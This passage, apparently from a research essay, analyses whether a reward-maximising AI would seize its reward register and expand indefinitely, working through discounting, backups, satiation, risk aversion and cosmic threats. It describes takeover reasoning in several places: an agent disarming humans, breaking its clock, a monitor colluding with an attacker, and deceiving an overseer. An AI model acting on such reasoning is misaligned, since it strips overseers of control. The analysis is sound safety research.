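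Eubanks thinks that a single system or many copies could work, but that many copies are more robust. A single system would have to spend most of its energy on observation, experiments and prediction, and keep getting better at them. An agent with one irreplaceable register is in this position, so Bostrom's suggestion that an AI could always build more computers to search for new defences is most convincing there. The case for a small defence is much stronger if the agent accepts backups.

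### A secure agent has more to lose

Even if copies count, a defence that is nearly enough may not satisfy a maximiser. Sandberg and Armstrong calculated how many copies would give an agent a chance of lasting forever, but a maximiser would choose to have many more unless it had a reason not to add another.

The step itself might be dangerous. Cohen pointed out in the Hear This Idea interview that untried actions become less attractive to an agent that is almost certain of its reward, and one of the hosts compared such actions to performing brain surgery on oneself. Cohen had in mind an agent that puts the chance of ever getting less than maximal reward at one in ten billion or lower.

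Any protective step could at most remove this agent's remaining one-in-ten-billion chance of failure. The agent should therefore refuse any step more likely than that to cause it to lose everything. A new kind of reactor with a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the register and all its backups would add at least ten times as much risk as it removed.

Cohen's example was the agent breaking apart its own computer, but the same arithmetic applies to anything that could destroy all its copies at once. Eubanks describes one way expansion could do this. A civilisation might send out probes that build copies of themselves from the materials they find. Copying errors could turn the probes into an evolving population, which might return and compete with the civilisation. Probes that never changed would avoid this problem but might not cope with unexpected conditions. Eubanks suggests there may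 be no safe middle course, and that a civilisation might decide not to send any probes.

Finnveden's estimate weakens this example, because it suggests that a machine could store its program for a billion years without a single random error. The probes might still change in unintended ways if they were intelligent enough to rewrite their own programs. However, an agent could send out simpler machines that only gather energy or build shields, and it might accept that some would break down in unfamiliar places.

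Cohen's remark also applies only to an agent that is already very secure. An agent that expects a 50% chance that people will shut it down would accept a plan with a 10% chance of ruin if the plan would otherwise remove the threat. The agent would become cautious only after it had gained power over people, so its caution wouldn't protect them during the takeover, though it might limit how much the agent took afterwards.

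The agent's caution also depends on the period the risk covers. Cohen's figure covers the whole future. If the agent instead faced a steady risk of one in ten billion every year, it would be much bolder. Suppose building a new defence had a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everything, but the finished defence would remove that yearly risk. After about 10,000 years, the defence would have prevented as much risk as it created. A long-horizon agent would build it, since 10,000 years is a very small part of the future it cares about.

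An agent that faces a constant common-mode risk can't reach the security Cohen described, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up to near certainty over an endless future. Such an agent would still have good reason to take dangerous steps if they reduced that risk.

### Where the balance would fall

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the danger of expanding could produce a balance point. Let R be the number of power plants that the agent devotes to its defence. Its yearly risk of losing everything is

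a/R + bR.

The term a/R is the danger from outside, which shrinks as the agent adds plants. The term bR is the danger from the defence itself, including accidents and machines that turn against the agent. Each new plant increases this danger by the same amount. The total is lowest when the next plant would add as much risk as it removed. At that point the slope of the total, −a/R² + b, equals zero, so R = √(a/b).

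If a is 10⁻⁶ and b is 10⁻¹⁰, the balance point is √10,000, or 100 plants. The table gives each risk as chances in a billion per year.

| Power plants | Danger from outside | Danger from the defence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000.1 |

With 10,000 plants, the agent is no safer than it was with one. If it had 100 plants and someone offered it another for free, it would refuse. It stops at 100 only because a larger defence would make it less secure, not because it dislikes using energy.

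The balance point could be much higher if the agent learned to build safely. Making b a million times smaller would raise it from 100 plants to 100,000. But it rises far less if protection works like independent copies. Suppose the outside danger is μ^N, with μ = 0.01, and each copy adds a risk of b. At b = 10⁻¹⁰, the agent is safest with five copies. If b is a million times smaller, it is safest with eight.

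How quickly extra defence reduces the risk therefore matters more than the exact size of the dangers. If each copy cuts the outside risk a hundredfold, further copies soon stop being useful, even to an extremely careful builder. If doubling the defence only halves the risk, as in the a/R model, the agent might build a very large defence. Backups of a file in distant places are probably closer to the first case. A defence against intelligent attackers may be closer to the second, or worse, because they can study the defence and look for a weakness that all its parts share.

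### A balance point that moves

An agent at the balance point would still like to be more secure. With 100 plants, it has a 20-in-a-billion chance each year of losing everything, so it can expect about 50 million years of reward. But it has no chance of lasting forever unless the risk keeps falling. A long-horizon agent would therefore have a strong reason to change the conditions that set the balance point.

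It could do so by improving its technology, although this wouldn't always lead to more expansion. If better shielding made *a* four times smaller, the balance point would fall from 100 plants to 50. If safer construction made *b* four times smaller, the balance point would rise to 200. The agent gains from both kinds of improvement, so we can't tell from the model alone whether its demand for energy would grow or shrink.

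Caution might also delay expansion without preventing it. The agent could build a new reactor far from the register and its backups, watch it for a thousand years and build the next one only if nothing went wrong. Its register would read 1 throughout, so it would lose no reward by waiting unless some other danger struck in the meantime. Humans would see a long pause followed by more construction. Eubanks's warning that "complacency is the kiss of death" applies to such an agent, since its yearly chance of survival has to keep improving.

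For independent copies, the required growth is so slow that it would hardly matter to people. Dangers that strike all the copies at once are a more serious problem for the case for a limited defence, because reducing them might take far more resources. Finnveden gives a reason to expect an agent to use those resources. In the same discussion, a reader asked whether a single ruling power might accept some risk of its values changing in exchange for ten times as much usable storage. He replied that it would have vast resources either way, so if its values were easy to satisfy, it would happily devote a lot of them to preventing unlikely disasters. An agent whose reward is already at its maximum is in much the same position, since it has little else to use its resources for. Finnveden allowed that this might not be worthwhile under values with a "pure time preference", which count later events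 for less simply because they are later.

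## The case that many reward-seeking agents would not care that far ahead

The arguments so far have mostly concerned agents with a discount rate near zero. Even a modest rate makes most long-term protection nearly worthless.

### What protection is worth to an agent that discounts

Suppose the register yields one unit of reward per year until the agent loses it. At a hazard rate of h, the register has a chance of e^(−ht) of surviving for t years. At a discount rate of δ (delta), a reward t years away counts for e^(−δt) of the same reward now. Multiplying these gives e^(−(δ+h)t), and adding that up over the whole future gives the value of the register in years of reward:

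V = 1/(δ + h)

Discounting and danger have the same effect on how much an agent values its register. The register is worth 20 years of reward to an agent that discounts at 5% a year and faces no danger, or to one that never discounts but faces a steady hazard rate of 5% a year.

Suppose the agent can cut its hazard rate from one in a million per year to one in ten million. (Cohen used the same two numbers, but for the chance of failure over a million years.) Without discounting, the register's value rises from one million years of reward to ten million. At a discount rate of 5%, it rises from 19.9996 years to 19.99996, a gain of about three hours.

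| Cut in the yearly hazard rate | Gain without discounting | Gain at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 90 years | 10 years |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 900 years | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 9,000 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 9 million years | 3 hours |

At a discount rate of 5% a year, a reward register can never be worth more than 20 years of reward. If the agent's risk of losing the register is already one in a million a year, removing that risk entirely would add less than four hours of reward to its value.

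The top row of the table is less reassuring. If people have a one-in-ten chance each year of shutting the agent down, cutting that risk to one in a hundred is worth ten years of reward to the agent, which is half the maximum it could ever have. The agent would therefore have a strong reason to disarm people, even though it would have little reason to build a comet shield.

Discounting also never reduces the gain from protection to zero. An agent that loses nothing by adding protection will use a continent's worth of energy to gain three hours of reward. It will stop only if it loses something by adding more. Suppose each tenfold cut in the hazard rate takes away one day of its reward. An agent that discounts at 5% would stop at a hazard rate of one in a million per year. If each cut took away only one second, it would stop at one in 100 billion. An agent that did not discount would never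 stop in either case.

Discounting also makes slow projects less valuable. If a shield takes a century to build, the rewards it protects count for less than 1% as much as the same rewards today.

How far ahead an agent looks also depends on the length of its steps. With γ = 0.99, all its future rewards are together worth at most 100 steps of reward. A hundred steps take less than two minutes if each lasts a second, and more than three months if each lasts a day.

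Cohen accepts that the argument fails for short-sighted agents. In the Hear This Idea interview, he said that a reinforcement learner might care only about its next five rewards, or discount later ones severely, and that "a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way". One reason is that such an agent gives up a large share of the rewards it cares about when it experiments. If it cares about five rewards and gives up one to test the camera with a piece of paper, it loses a fifth of them.

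He found it hard to imagine an agent that only optimises the next hour taking over the world. But he pointed out that the agent might break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never arrives, and it would then have a much longer future to protect. Developers should therefore ask how long it would take the agent to break the clock, which might be much less time than seizing power would take.

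### Agents that want a high score on one task

Developers usually give a language model a single reward at the end of a task, so it might learn to care about that reward and nothing later. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an agent that wants a high reward on its current episode, which is the set of actions that share a reward with its current action.

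Such an agent has very little to protect. Suppose it collects reward steadily during an episode lasting T years, with a hazard rate of h per year for losing the register. Its chance of losing the register before the end is about hT, and doing so removes half the episode's reward on average, so the agent's expected loss is about hT²/2 years of reward. If h is one in a million, that is 26 minutes of reward for a ten-year episode and a fifth of a microsecond for a one-hour episode.

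The danger depends on how long the agent thinks its episode is. Redwood Research thinks an AI is unlikely to be able to disempower people before receiving its reward for one small job, such as building a single training environment. But if the AI treats its whole deployment as one episode, a takeover becomes a much more plausible way of getting a high reward.

Agents with short episodes might also work together. An AI that monitors another AI might not report an attack if the attacker convinced it to expect a reward after the takeover. The monitor wouldn't need to care about the distant future, as long as it expected the reward to count towards its own episode.

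Cohen has proposed sealing a person in a room with the agent, where they ask it questions and give it rewards. The episode ends before the person leaves, and the agent cares only about rewards it gets before then. It might still flatter or deceive the person for a higher score, but it would gain nothing by persuading them to do something after leaving. One of the interviewers worried that short episodes would limit what the agent could learn. Cohen replied that it could learn from every earlier episode while caring only about the current one. The drawback is that the agent can help the world only through what the person understands and takes out of the room.

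Developers could shorten the horizon further, to a single action. Under a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, an overseer judges how useful each action seems for the future, and that judgement counts towards the action's reward. Because the overseer looks ahead, the agent can do useful long-term work without caring about later rewards. Redwood Research thinks it would be nearly impossible to take over with one action, but it isn't much reassured by the difficulty of coordinating many actions, because it finds the arguments for that difficulty fragile.

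### Wants that are cheap to satisfy

If an AI wants only a high score, developers could give it one. In 2026, Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argued that they should consider doing so, because refusing gives the AI a needless reason to work against them.

In the example, an AI called Alex wants developers to calculate a training update using a reward of 1. It doesn't care whether they apply the update to the version of Alex in use, so they give up almost nothing by granting the wish. Developers promise to calculate the update after every task unless they catch Alex undermining their control, and they add a small bonus for good work. Alex would not exchange a guaranteed reward of 1 for any plan with more than a 1% chance of ending in 0.

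In theory, Alex would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were higher than 0.99 times the chance that the developers would keep their promise. If it were 95% sure they would, it would need about a 94% chance of success. A sufficiently powerful AI might have odds that good. Redwood Research accepts this limit and warns that AIs "vastly more powerful than humanity" would still be at high risk of taking control, even if satisfying their unintended wants took few resources.

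A want that is easy to satisfy today can be very hard to guarantee forever. If Alex wants a reward for this task, the developers can safely give it one, because its wants end with the task. If an AI instead wants them to store its program permanently, the storage may cost only a few dollars a year, but the AI has the same reason to worry about comets and hostile governments as an agent protecting its reward register.

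An AI might also want other things. Redwood Research imagines an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy with few resources and 10% ambitious. Once developers satisfy the easy ones, the ambitious 10% directs nearly everything it does. The AI would still be more careful than a purely ambitious one, because it would lose the easy rewards if it were caught. But as with the routes to endless demand that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, one unsatisfied want is enough to keep it seeking more resources.

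Developers have reasons to keep an AI unsatisfied, because an AI that is sure of its reward might give up after its code fails a test for the tenth time. Training could restore its effort, but Redwood Research warns that this might also make the AI care more about extra reward and less about the reward it is guaranteed, which might make it harder to satisfy.

### Agents content with "good enough"

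A satisficer is an agent that accepts any plan meeting a fixed standard, even if a better plan exists. Suppose it wants a 99% chance of keeping its register for a million years. If independent copies each failed about once a century, four would be enough, and the agent would have no reason to build a fifth. This is satiation, and unlike discounting, it doesn't depend on protection involving a trade-off.

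The standard must be one the agent can meet. Suppose the satisficer wants a 99% chance of lasting a billion years but faces a one-in-a-billion yearly risk that would destroy every copy. Its chance can't exceed 37% unless it reduces that risk, and reaching 99% would require cutting it about a hundredfold. Until it can do that, it has no acceptable plan, and if it is designed to keep looking for one, it will behave much like a maximiser. A target such as "99% forever" would be worse, because any constant risk, however small, would make it unreachable.

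Bostrom objected that even if an agent's target is easy to meet, the first acceptable plan it finds might be an extreme one. For example, a satisficer might reach its target by building a second AI and telling it to maximise the register's security. The second AI would keep expanding even after the satisficer had met its target.

One remedy is to restrict the plans the agent chooses from. Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers describes agents that pick at random from the best of a range of ordinary actions. Suppose one in a million of the plans people normally propose is disastrous, and the agent picks at random from the best 1%. Even if every disastrous plan is in that 1%, the agent has only a one-in-10,000 chance of picking one. This protection weakens if the agent makes many choices this way, or if the ordinary plans are more dangerous than the developers thought.

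An agent could also have preferences about its own actions. For example, it might want to keep its register secure without ever taking a power station that people use, however much energy it would gain by doing so. These preferences can be rational, because an agent can rank whole histories, including its own actions, as consistently as it ranks outcomes.

An agent with such a preference might seize one power station now to stop people from reprogramming it to seize ten, if it wants to break the rule as rarely as possible over its whole existence. A rule that applies only to the agent's next action avoids this problem. But like a dislike of using energy, it would have a loophole unless it also covered building and instructing other machines.

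Training an agent to follow the rule would be harder than training it to get results. A shipping company can count the parcels its software delivered by the end of the day, but may take months to discover that the software broke customs law. The agent would also have to care about the rule itself, because a penalty delivered through the register would stop working once the agent had seized the register.

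### Agents that dislike gambling with resources

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes training AIs so that each extra dollar matters less to them than the one before. Its main example is an AI that scores its wealth of w dollars as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

The score starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. Suppose this AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would get nothing if it failed. Owning the universe scores almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth about 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised, they need to offer it only about $394. That amount scores 0.98, and 51% of 0.98 is slightly more than 0.5.

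The $394 can be paid as a lump sum or a wage. A yearly payment that never ends is worth the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, as with V when the hazard rate is zero. At a discount rate of 10%, $394 is worth about $39 a year, or roughly 10 cents a day. An AI with a risk aversion 10,000 times weaker would need $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that this could still be economical for a very capable worker.

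Capping an agent's reward does not give it the same preferences. If its register can never read more than 1, that limits how good each moment can be, but the agent can still gain by having more of them. Suppose a long-horizon agent has a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing its register while people are in charge, and would have a 1-in-a-million chance each year after a takeover. It can expect 100 years of reward if it cooperates and a million if its takeover succeeds. An attempt with only a 1-in-5,000 chance of success therefore gives it 200 expected years, twice what it gets by cooperating, so the agent should try it.

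Discounting would make the same agent far more cautious, even with the same cap on its reward. At a 5% annual discount rate, cooperation is worth 16.7 years of reward and a successful takeover is worth 20, so the chance of success would have to be above 83% for a takeover to be the better choice.

How much an agent with capped reward wants more resources depends on how much security those resources would bring. A risk-averse AI's attitude to resources, by contrast, would be part of its preferences and would not change with the threats it faced.

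*Risk-Averse AIs* recommends paying AIs in money or computing time, although points would be cheaper. Developers might make an AI risk-averse about points while it also wanted paperclips and was willing to gamble everything to make more of them. Money can buy almost anything an AI might want, so the hope is that an AI trained to be cautious with money would have to be cautious about whatever it wanted to buy.

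A risk-averse AI is less willing to gamble, but it still wants more. With $1,000, the AI in the example already has more than 99.99% of the highest possible score, but it would still take another dollar if that were free and safe. It would also choose a takeover if it were surer of winning than of being paid. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts this limit for extremely powerful AIs and instead proposes making deals with earlier, less powerful ones. Developers also can't safely test whether an AI that learned caution from small bets would stay cautious given a real chance to seize power.

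Losing the register could be unusually hard to compensate for. *Risk-Averse AIs* discusses the concern that a risk-averse AI might seize power to prevent a catastrophe, and argues that the AI would care almost as much about softening one. An AI that values paperclips could spend its wages on a few paperclips now, and so achieve something whatever happened later. An agent that cares only about keeping its register forever could not soften the loss this way, because no payment can make up for it.

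### Whether training produces an agent that aims at reward

All these agents want reward in some form. Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), which Cohen's interviewers raised, disputes that training usually produces such agents. It is about common training methods that adjust a program to make the actions that led to reward more likely.

If a person trains a litter-collecting robot by pressing a button whenever it puts something in the bin, each press strengthens the calculations that led it to do so, such as recognising a can and closing the gripper. The robot may later learn what the button does, but on Turner's account it won't necessarily want to press it, because training has strengthened calculations about litter. A robot that cared about litter might even avoid the button, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning up.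 In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner repeats his suggestion of replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something an agent would enjoy.

One reply is that training favours programs that get the most reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when litter goes into the bin, training favours wanting clean streets just as much as wanting reward. A robot that aims at reward scores higher only when the person makes mistakes, such as rewarding it for hiding litter under a bush. Large training programs probably contain many such mistakes.

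*When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. A simple training method can produce a program that does its own planning, and that program might plan for reward even though the training method does no planning.

Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen existing thoughts about reward. He still predicts that ordinary training won't by itself produce an AI that reliably chooses reward over completing its task.

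In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen gives part of his reply without using the word "reward". He argues that an agent that must learn new tasks as it goes, like his video-game player, needs some observation of how well it is doing. Any such observation reaches the agent through something physical that the agent could tamper with. His example is an assistant that cares only about hearing a person say something like "perfect, that's great". It could please the person or interfere with what its microphone picks up. He also doubts that an agent could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

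This reply is strongest for agents that keep learning what to do after training. A robot that has already learned to want clean streets needs to see the streets, but it doesn't need anyone to tell it that clean streets are good. Cohen would describe this robot as a reward maximiser with an enormous built-in bias towards one theory of where reward comes from. He regards the two descriptions as equivalent, but thinks his shows more clearly how strong the bias would have to be.

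The interviewers also raised evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants without making most of them care about that goal. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can test a behaviour only in real lives. People haven't had time to evolve to make the most of sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could test a program in imagined situations, including ones where an old habit no longer brings reward. He therefore expects future training to be much faster than evolution at weeding out programs that don't maximise reward. However, this would produce an agent that seizes its register only if the imagined situations included tampering and the algorithm counted the resulting reward as a success.

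Even an agent that didn't care about reward might seize the register. The litter robot could take over the button to stop people from training it to want something else. Once nobody could retrain it, it would have no reason to defend the button for a million years. But if it wanted the streets to stay clean forever, it would have as much reason to defend them as a reward-seeker that cared equally far ahead would have to defend its reward.

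## What distant and cosmic threats would demand

The protection a long-horizon agent would want depends on what could still destroy its register after it had made a few backups. Cohen's example was a comet. Over longer periods the agent would also face exploding stars, the death of the Sun and perhaps the decay of matter, and at any time it might meet another agent that wanted the same resources. An agent that discounts at 5% a year could ignore nearly all of these threats.

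### Faults and breakdowns

The smallest and most frequent danger is a flipped bit in computer memory, which cosmic rays and other disturbances occasionally cause. At the failure rate Finnveden used, an unprotected 64-bit register would have one bit flip about every three million years. The agent's program is much larger. If it filled a terabyte, about 120 of its bits would flip every day.

Storing each bit several times protects stored data, but the agent also has to calculate, and a mistake in one step can spoil every later step. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) describes the standard remedy. The agent splits a calculation into parts, runs each part on several pieces of hardware, and passes on the most common answer. It can keep the error rate constant by increasing the hardware only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 10²⁰ steps to 10⁴⁰ doubles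 the hardware needed.

Error correction would also make accidental computer viruses less likely. Biological viruses evolve because cells and viruses make mistakes when they copy genes. Finnveden and colleagues think that something similar could evolve among AI systems without anyone designing it, but that this would be harder if almost every copy were exact, because there would be little variation.

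Machines also wear out and lose power. Finnveden's estimate for five storage sites relied on someone restoring lost data within a day. If restoring a site took a month, all five would fail together about once in four million years. Nine sites would make up for the slower repairs.

### Impacts and explosions

The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of permanently destroying human civilisation, or one in a million per year. Finnveden and colleagues use his figure and list the largest contributors as asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and, on some ways of counting, natural pandemics. If the same risk applied to the agent and never fell, the agent could expect about a million years of reward, no matter how many copies it kept on Earth.

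The agent would be harder to destroy than people. It could not catch a disease. The other two dangers become global mainly because they throw up enough dust to block the Sun for years, which kills plants and whatever eats them. An agent with nuclear power or stored fuel could wait for the dust to settle. Running a one-watt register for five years takes about 44 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric car batteries hold. If the agent also had to run industry that used a gigawatt of electricity, it would need about six tonnes of uranium-235 for the five years, assuming its reactors turned a third of the heat into electricity.

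The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, did most of its global damage through the atmosphere. A sufficiently large object could melt the Earth's surface and make stored fuel useless, but objects much larger than that asteroid are significantly rarer. Finnveden and colleagues expect future technology to detect and deflect asteroids very effectively. Telescopes, a deflection system and a fuel store would therefore deal with most of the danger in Cohen's example, and none of them has to keep growing.

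An exploding star or a gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from a collapsing or colliding star) could threaten a whole solar system, including any backups on the Moon or Mars. Neither is among the largest contributors to Ord's estimate, so the yearly risk to people is probably well below one in a million. Defending against either threat would mean putting copies around other stars.

It is less clear how far apart the copies should be. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a civilisation trying to outlive the Earth could stay in a few solar systems, only a few light-years apart. Armstrong and Sandberg, who also wrote about backup copies, argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that a civilisation based around a small number of stars remains vulnerable to nearby explosions and has good reason to spread across the galaxy. Copies close together can replace each other quickly, but one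 burst might hit several. If they are 1,000 light-years apart, a replacement takes at least 2,000 years, because news of the loss has to travel one way and the replacement the other, but that is fast enough for dangers this rare.

### Leaving the Sun

The Sun sets a firmer deadline. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that changes in the Sun will kill all plants, animals and other complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, and that it will consume the planet in seven to eight billion.

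Sending one expedition to another star would take a lot of energy by today's standards but very little compared with the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg take 500 tonnes as an upper limit for a machine that can build copies of itself from the materials it finds. At 1% of the speed of light, it would reach a star ten light-years away in 1,000 years. Slowing down with the fission rocket they describe would require about 140 more tonnes of fuel and engine. A launcher that wasted half its energy would use about 6 × 10¹⁸ joules to send the whole load, roughly what 180 one-gigawatt power stations produce in a year.

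Armstrong and Sandberg went further and calculated what it would take to send such machines to every galaxy within reach. In their plan, one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers mining there. The metal becomes more solar collectors, which power faster mining, and after 31 years the whole planet has become a swarm of collectors around the Sun. The swarm then powers the launch of probes directly at their target galaxies. They also considered a much smaller machine, weighing 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can already grow into a large structure.

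| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies reached | Time using all the Sun's output, 30-gram machine | The same, 500-tonne machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.13 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

They say the assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the weakest part of the design. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram would destroy a probe. They estimate that the agent would have to launch about 31 probes at the most distant galaxies for one to arrive, and they allow for 40. The number needed rises exponentially with the amount of dust. With ten times as much dust, one arrival would take about 700 trillion probes.

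If they are roughly right, even a defence that covered billions of galaxies would not need much energy. An agent that spread the six-hour launch over a million years would use less than a billionth of the Sun's output. Stellar explosions and the death of the Sun are slow or rare enough to allow that delay, so any reason to dismantle a planet in 31 years would have to come from elsewhere.

### Rivals

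A comet stays the same size however good the agent's deflector is, but a rival might study the agent's defences and build whatever would defeat them. The agent therefore can't work out how much protection is enough without knowing what its rivals have or could get.

The AI's first potential rivals are people, who might try to switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people could also build a second superintelligence that competed with it. Finnveden and colleagues consider how an institution that already dominated the world could prevent such challenges. At the extreme, it could assign one AI to watch each person. In 2022, renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour, so watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's economic output. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of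 between six and 300 per decade. Two decades at the slower rate would reduce the annual cost to about $19 trillion.

They think that far less control would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop anyone from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or leaving for parts of space it didn't govern. A dominant agent could limit the defence it needed in the same way, by keeping its rivals weak, but this would still be bad for the people it kept weak.

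Stopping people from leaving could take the agent far from Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a small group could head for a distant galaxy so fast that by the time anyone noticed, nobody could catch it. The surest way to prevent this is to arrive first, with what they call "police probes" in most of the reachable universe. The probes could leave the galaxies unused. They would only have to stop a rival from getting started, which takes much less than defeating one that already controls a galaxy.

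The agent's copies could also become rivals. Finnveden and colleagues note that copies of a human brain might conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Copies of a reward-seeking agent would have the same problem if each cared only about its own register. If they all wanted the same thing, error correction could preserve that goal over any distance, and they could agree in advance on how to settle disputes.

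### Rivals from elsewhere

The agent couldn't keep an alien civilisation weak before finding it. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution could keep its power, with aliens as the one exception, since they might be equally strong or stronger when the two first met. They cite models in which that meeting is probably billions of years away, even assuming aliens are fairly common. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021) describes the rate at which expanding civilisations appear as "radically uncertain over many orders of magnitude".

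To see why this uncertainty matters, suppose the agent expects to meet one rival and the side with more power stations wins. The agent knows only that the rival has between one and a trillion stations, with each tenfold range equally likely.

| The agent's power stations | Chance that the rival has more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 1 million | 50% |
| 1 billion | 25% |
| 1 trillion | 0% |

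Each thousandfold increase in the number of power stations lowers the agent's risk of losing by 25 percentage points. With a billion stations, it still has a one-in-four chance of losing, and it would need 999 billion more to remove that risk. With independent backups, the first few copies remove nearly all the risk. If the agent gives up nothing by building more stations, it will continue until it can match the strongest rival it thinks possible.

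The trillion in the table is invented, and the agent wouldn't know the true maximum, which would depend on how long and how fast the rival had been growing. Olson (2016) studied two such civilisations in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* and found that if a young civilisation can see another one expanding, its own expansion will almost always be limited to some extent, because the two will eventually meet at a boundary. Faster spacecraft help the younger one only up to a point, presumably because the older one has been using them for longer.

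What happens at the boundary depends on whether attack or defence is easier. If nobody can threaten territory that someone else holds, the agent needs only enough equipment to hold its own territory. Finnveden and colleagues say the outcome is hard to predict if invasion or destruction is feasible.

Armstrong and Sandberg think the uncertainty favours expanding early. Two civilisations might both be happy to leave the universe empty, but each would worry that the other might take the universe and later use it against it. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that "any risk is always minimised by grabbing the universe first".

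An agent protecting its reward signal would not always expand. Expansion might attract the attention of a more powerful rival, or it might create one, if distant copies changed in ways the agent didn't intend. An agent that thought these dangers greater than the danger of expanding too late would stay small. But an agent that thinks aliens might exist, and that more territory would help, has a motive to expand even if none exist.

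Among outside threats, only rivals create a demand for resources that has no fixed size. The agent could estimate in advance the resources needed to correct bit errors, deflect asteroids or move to another star, and preparing for these threats would not change the amount. However, even an agent alone in the universe would need a total supply of resources that grew without limit, because it would have to keep the register running.

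### Keeping the register running

A register and the circuit that reads it might run on one watt. Over 10²⁰ years, they would use about 3 × 10²⁷ joules, roughly what the Sun emits in eight seconds. A longer period would require more energy.

| How long one watt lasts | Energy | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 3 × 10¹³ joules | A one-gigawatt power station running for 9 hours |
| 10²⁰ years | 3 × 10²⁷ joules | The Sun's output for 8 seconds |
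| 10⁴⁰ years | 3 × 10⁴⁷ joules | All the mass of nearly two Suns, turned into energy |
| 6 × 10⁶⁰ years | 2 × 10⁶⁸ joules | All the mass of about 10²¹ Suns, turned into energy |

The last row is roughly the number of stars in the 4.13 billion galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach, if those galaxies resemble the Milky Way. The agent's planning program would need far more power than the register. If it used ten megawatts, each supply of energy would last a ten-millionth as long.

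An agent that didn't discount would therefore have a use for every star it could reach, even if it had no enemies. But fuel is worth storing only if the agent is likely to survive long enough to burn it. If the agent faces a common-mode risk of one in a billion per year, its chance of lasting 20 billion years is about two in a billion, so it has almost no reason to store fuel for any time after that. Running on one watt for 20 billion years would take about as much energy as 20 large power stations produce in a year. The agent would need an astronomical amount of fuel only after it had dealt with nearly every other danger.

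### Whether finite energy could last forever

In 1979, the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue forever on a finite store of energy. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, restate his argument and then try to refute it.

Dyson assumed that a thinking system could run more slowly at lower temperatures. If the temperature T halves, the system thinks half as fast and uses energy at a quarter of the rate, so each thought takes half as much energy. The system must also radiate its waste heat. The most it can radiate falls as T³, while the heat it produces falls only as T², so below a certain temperature it would overheat.

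His solution was hibernation. The system thinks for a fraction of the time and radiates heat all the time. If that fraction shrinks in proportion to T, the amount of thinking per year falls as T² and the energy used per year falls as T³. Suppose the system lets its temperature fall as t^(−0.4), where t is time. Then

thinking per year ∝ t^(−0.8) and energy per year ∝ t^(−1.2).

Over the whole future, the total amount of thinking is infinite, but the total energy used is finite. If the system starts at time 1 with one unit of thinking and one unit of energy per unit of time, by time 100,000 it has done 45 units of thinking and used 4.5 units of energy. By time 10 billion, it has done 495 units of thinking and used 4.95 units of energy, and it will never use more than five. An agent that counts its rewards per step of its program, rather than per year, could collect an unlimited number of rewards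 this way.

Krauss and Starkman object that the expansion of the universe appears to be accelerating. If that continues, faint radiation will fill space at a constant temperature, about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero by their formula. The system can't stay colder than this without using energy to run a refrigerator. Each thought then needs some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

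They think hibernation would fail even without the acceleration. The system would need an alarm clock to wake it, and the clock would need energy and eventually break. If it broke during hibernation, the system couldn't repair it.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that Dyson's scheme does not work if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, but that he later defended its core by replacing digital computers with analog ones. Finnveden and colleagues explain that the methods for correcting errors over billions of years require information in discrete values, such as zeros and ones. Going analog would therefore be a bad trade-off for an agent guarding its register, because it would save energy but lose its best protection against small errors.

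Krauss and Starkman's most general argument is that no finite system can perform an infinite number of calculations, except by endlessly reshuffling the same data, which they don't consider life. A computer can in principle shuffle data without producing heat, if it works slowly enough and stays in balance with its surroundings. But erasing data produces heat, and a system with finite memory has to erase old data to make room for new.

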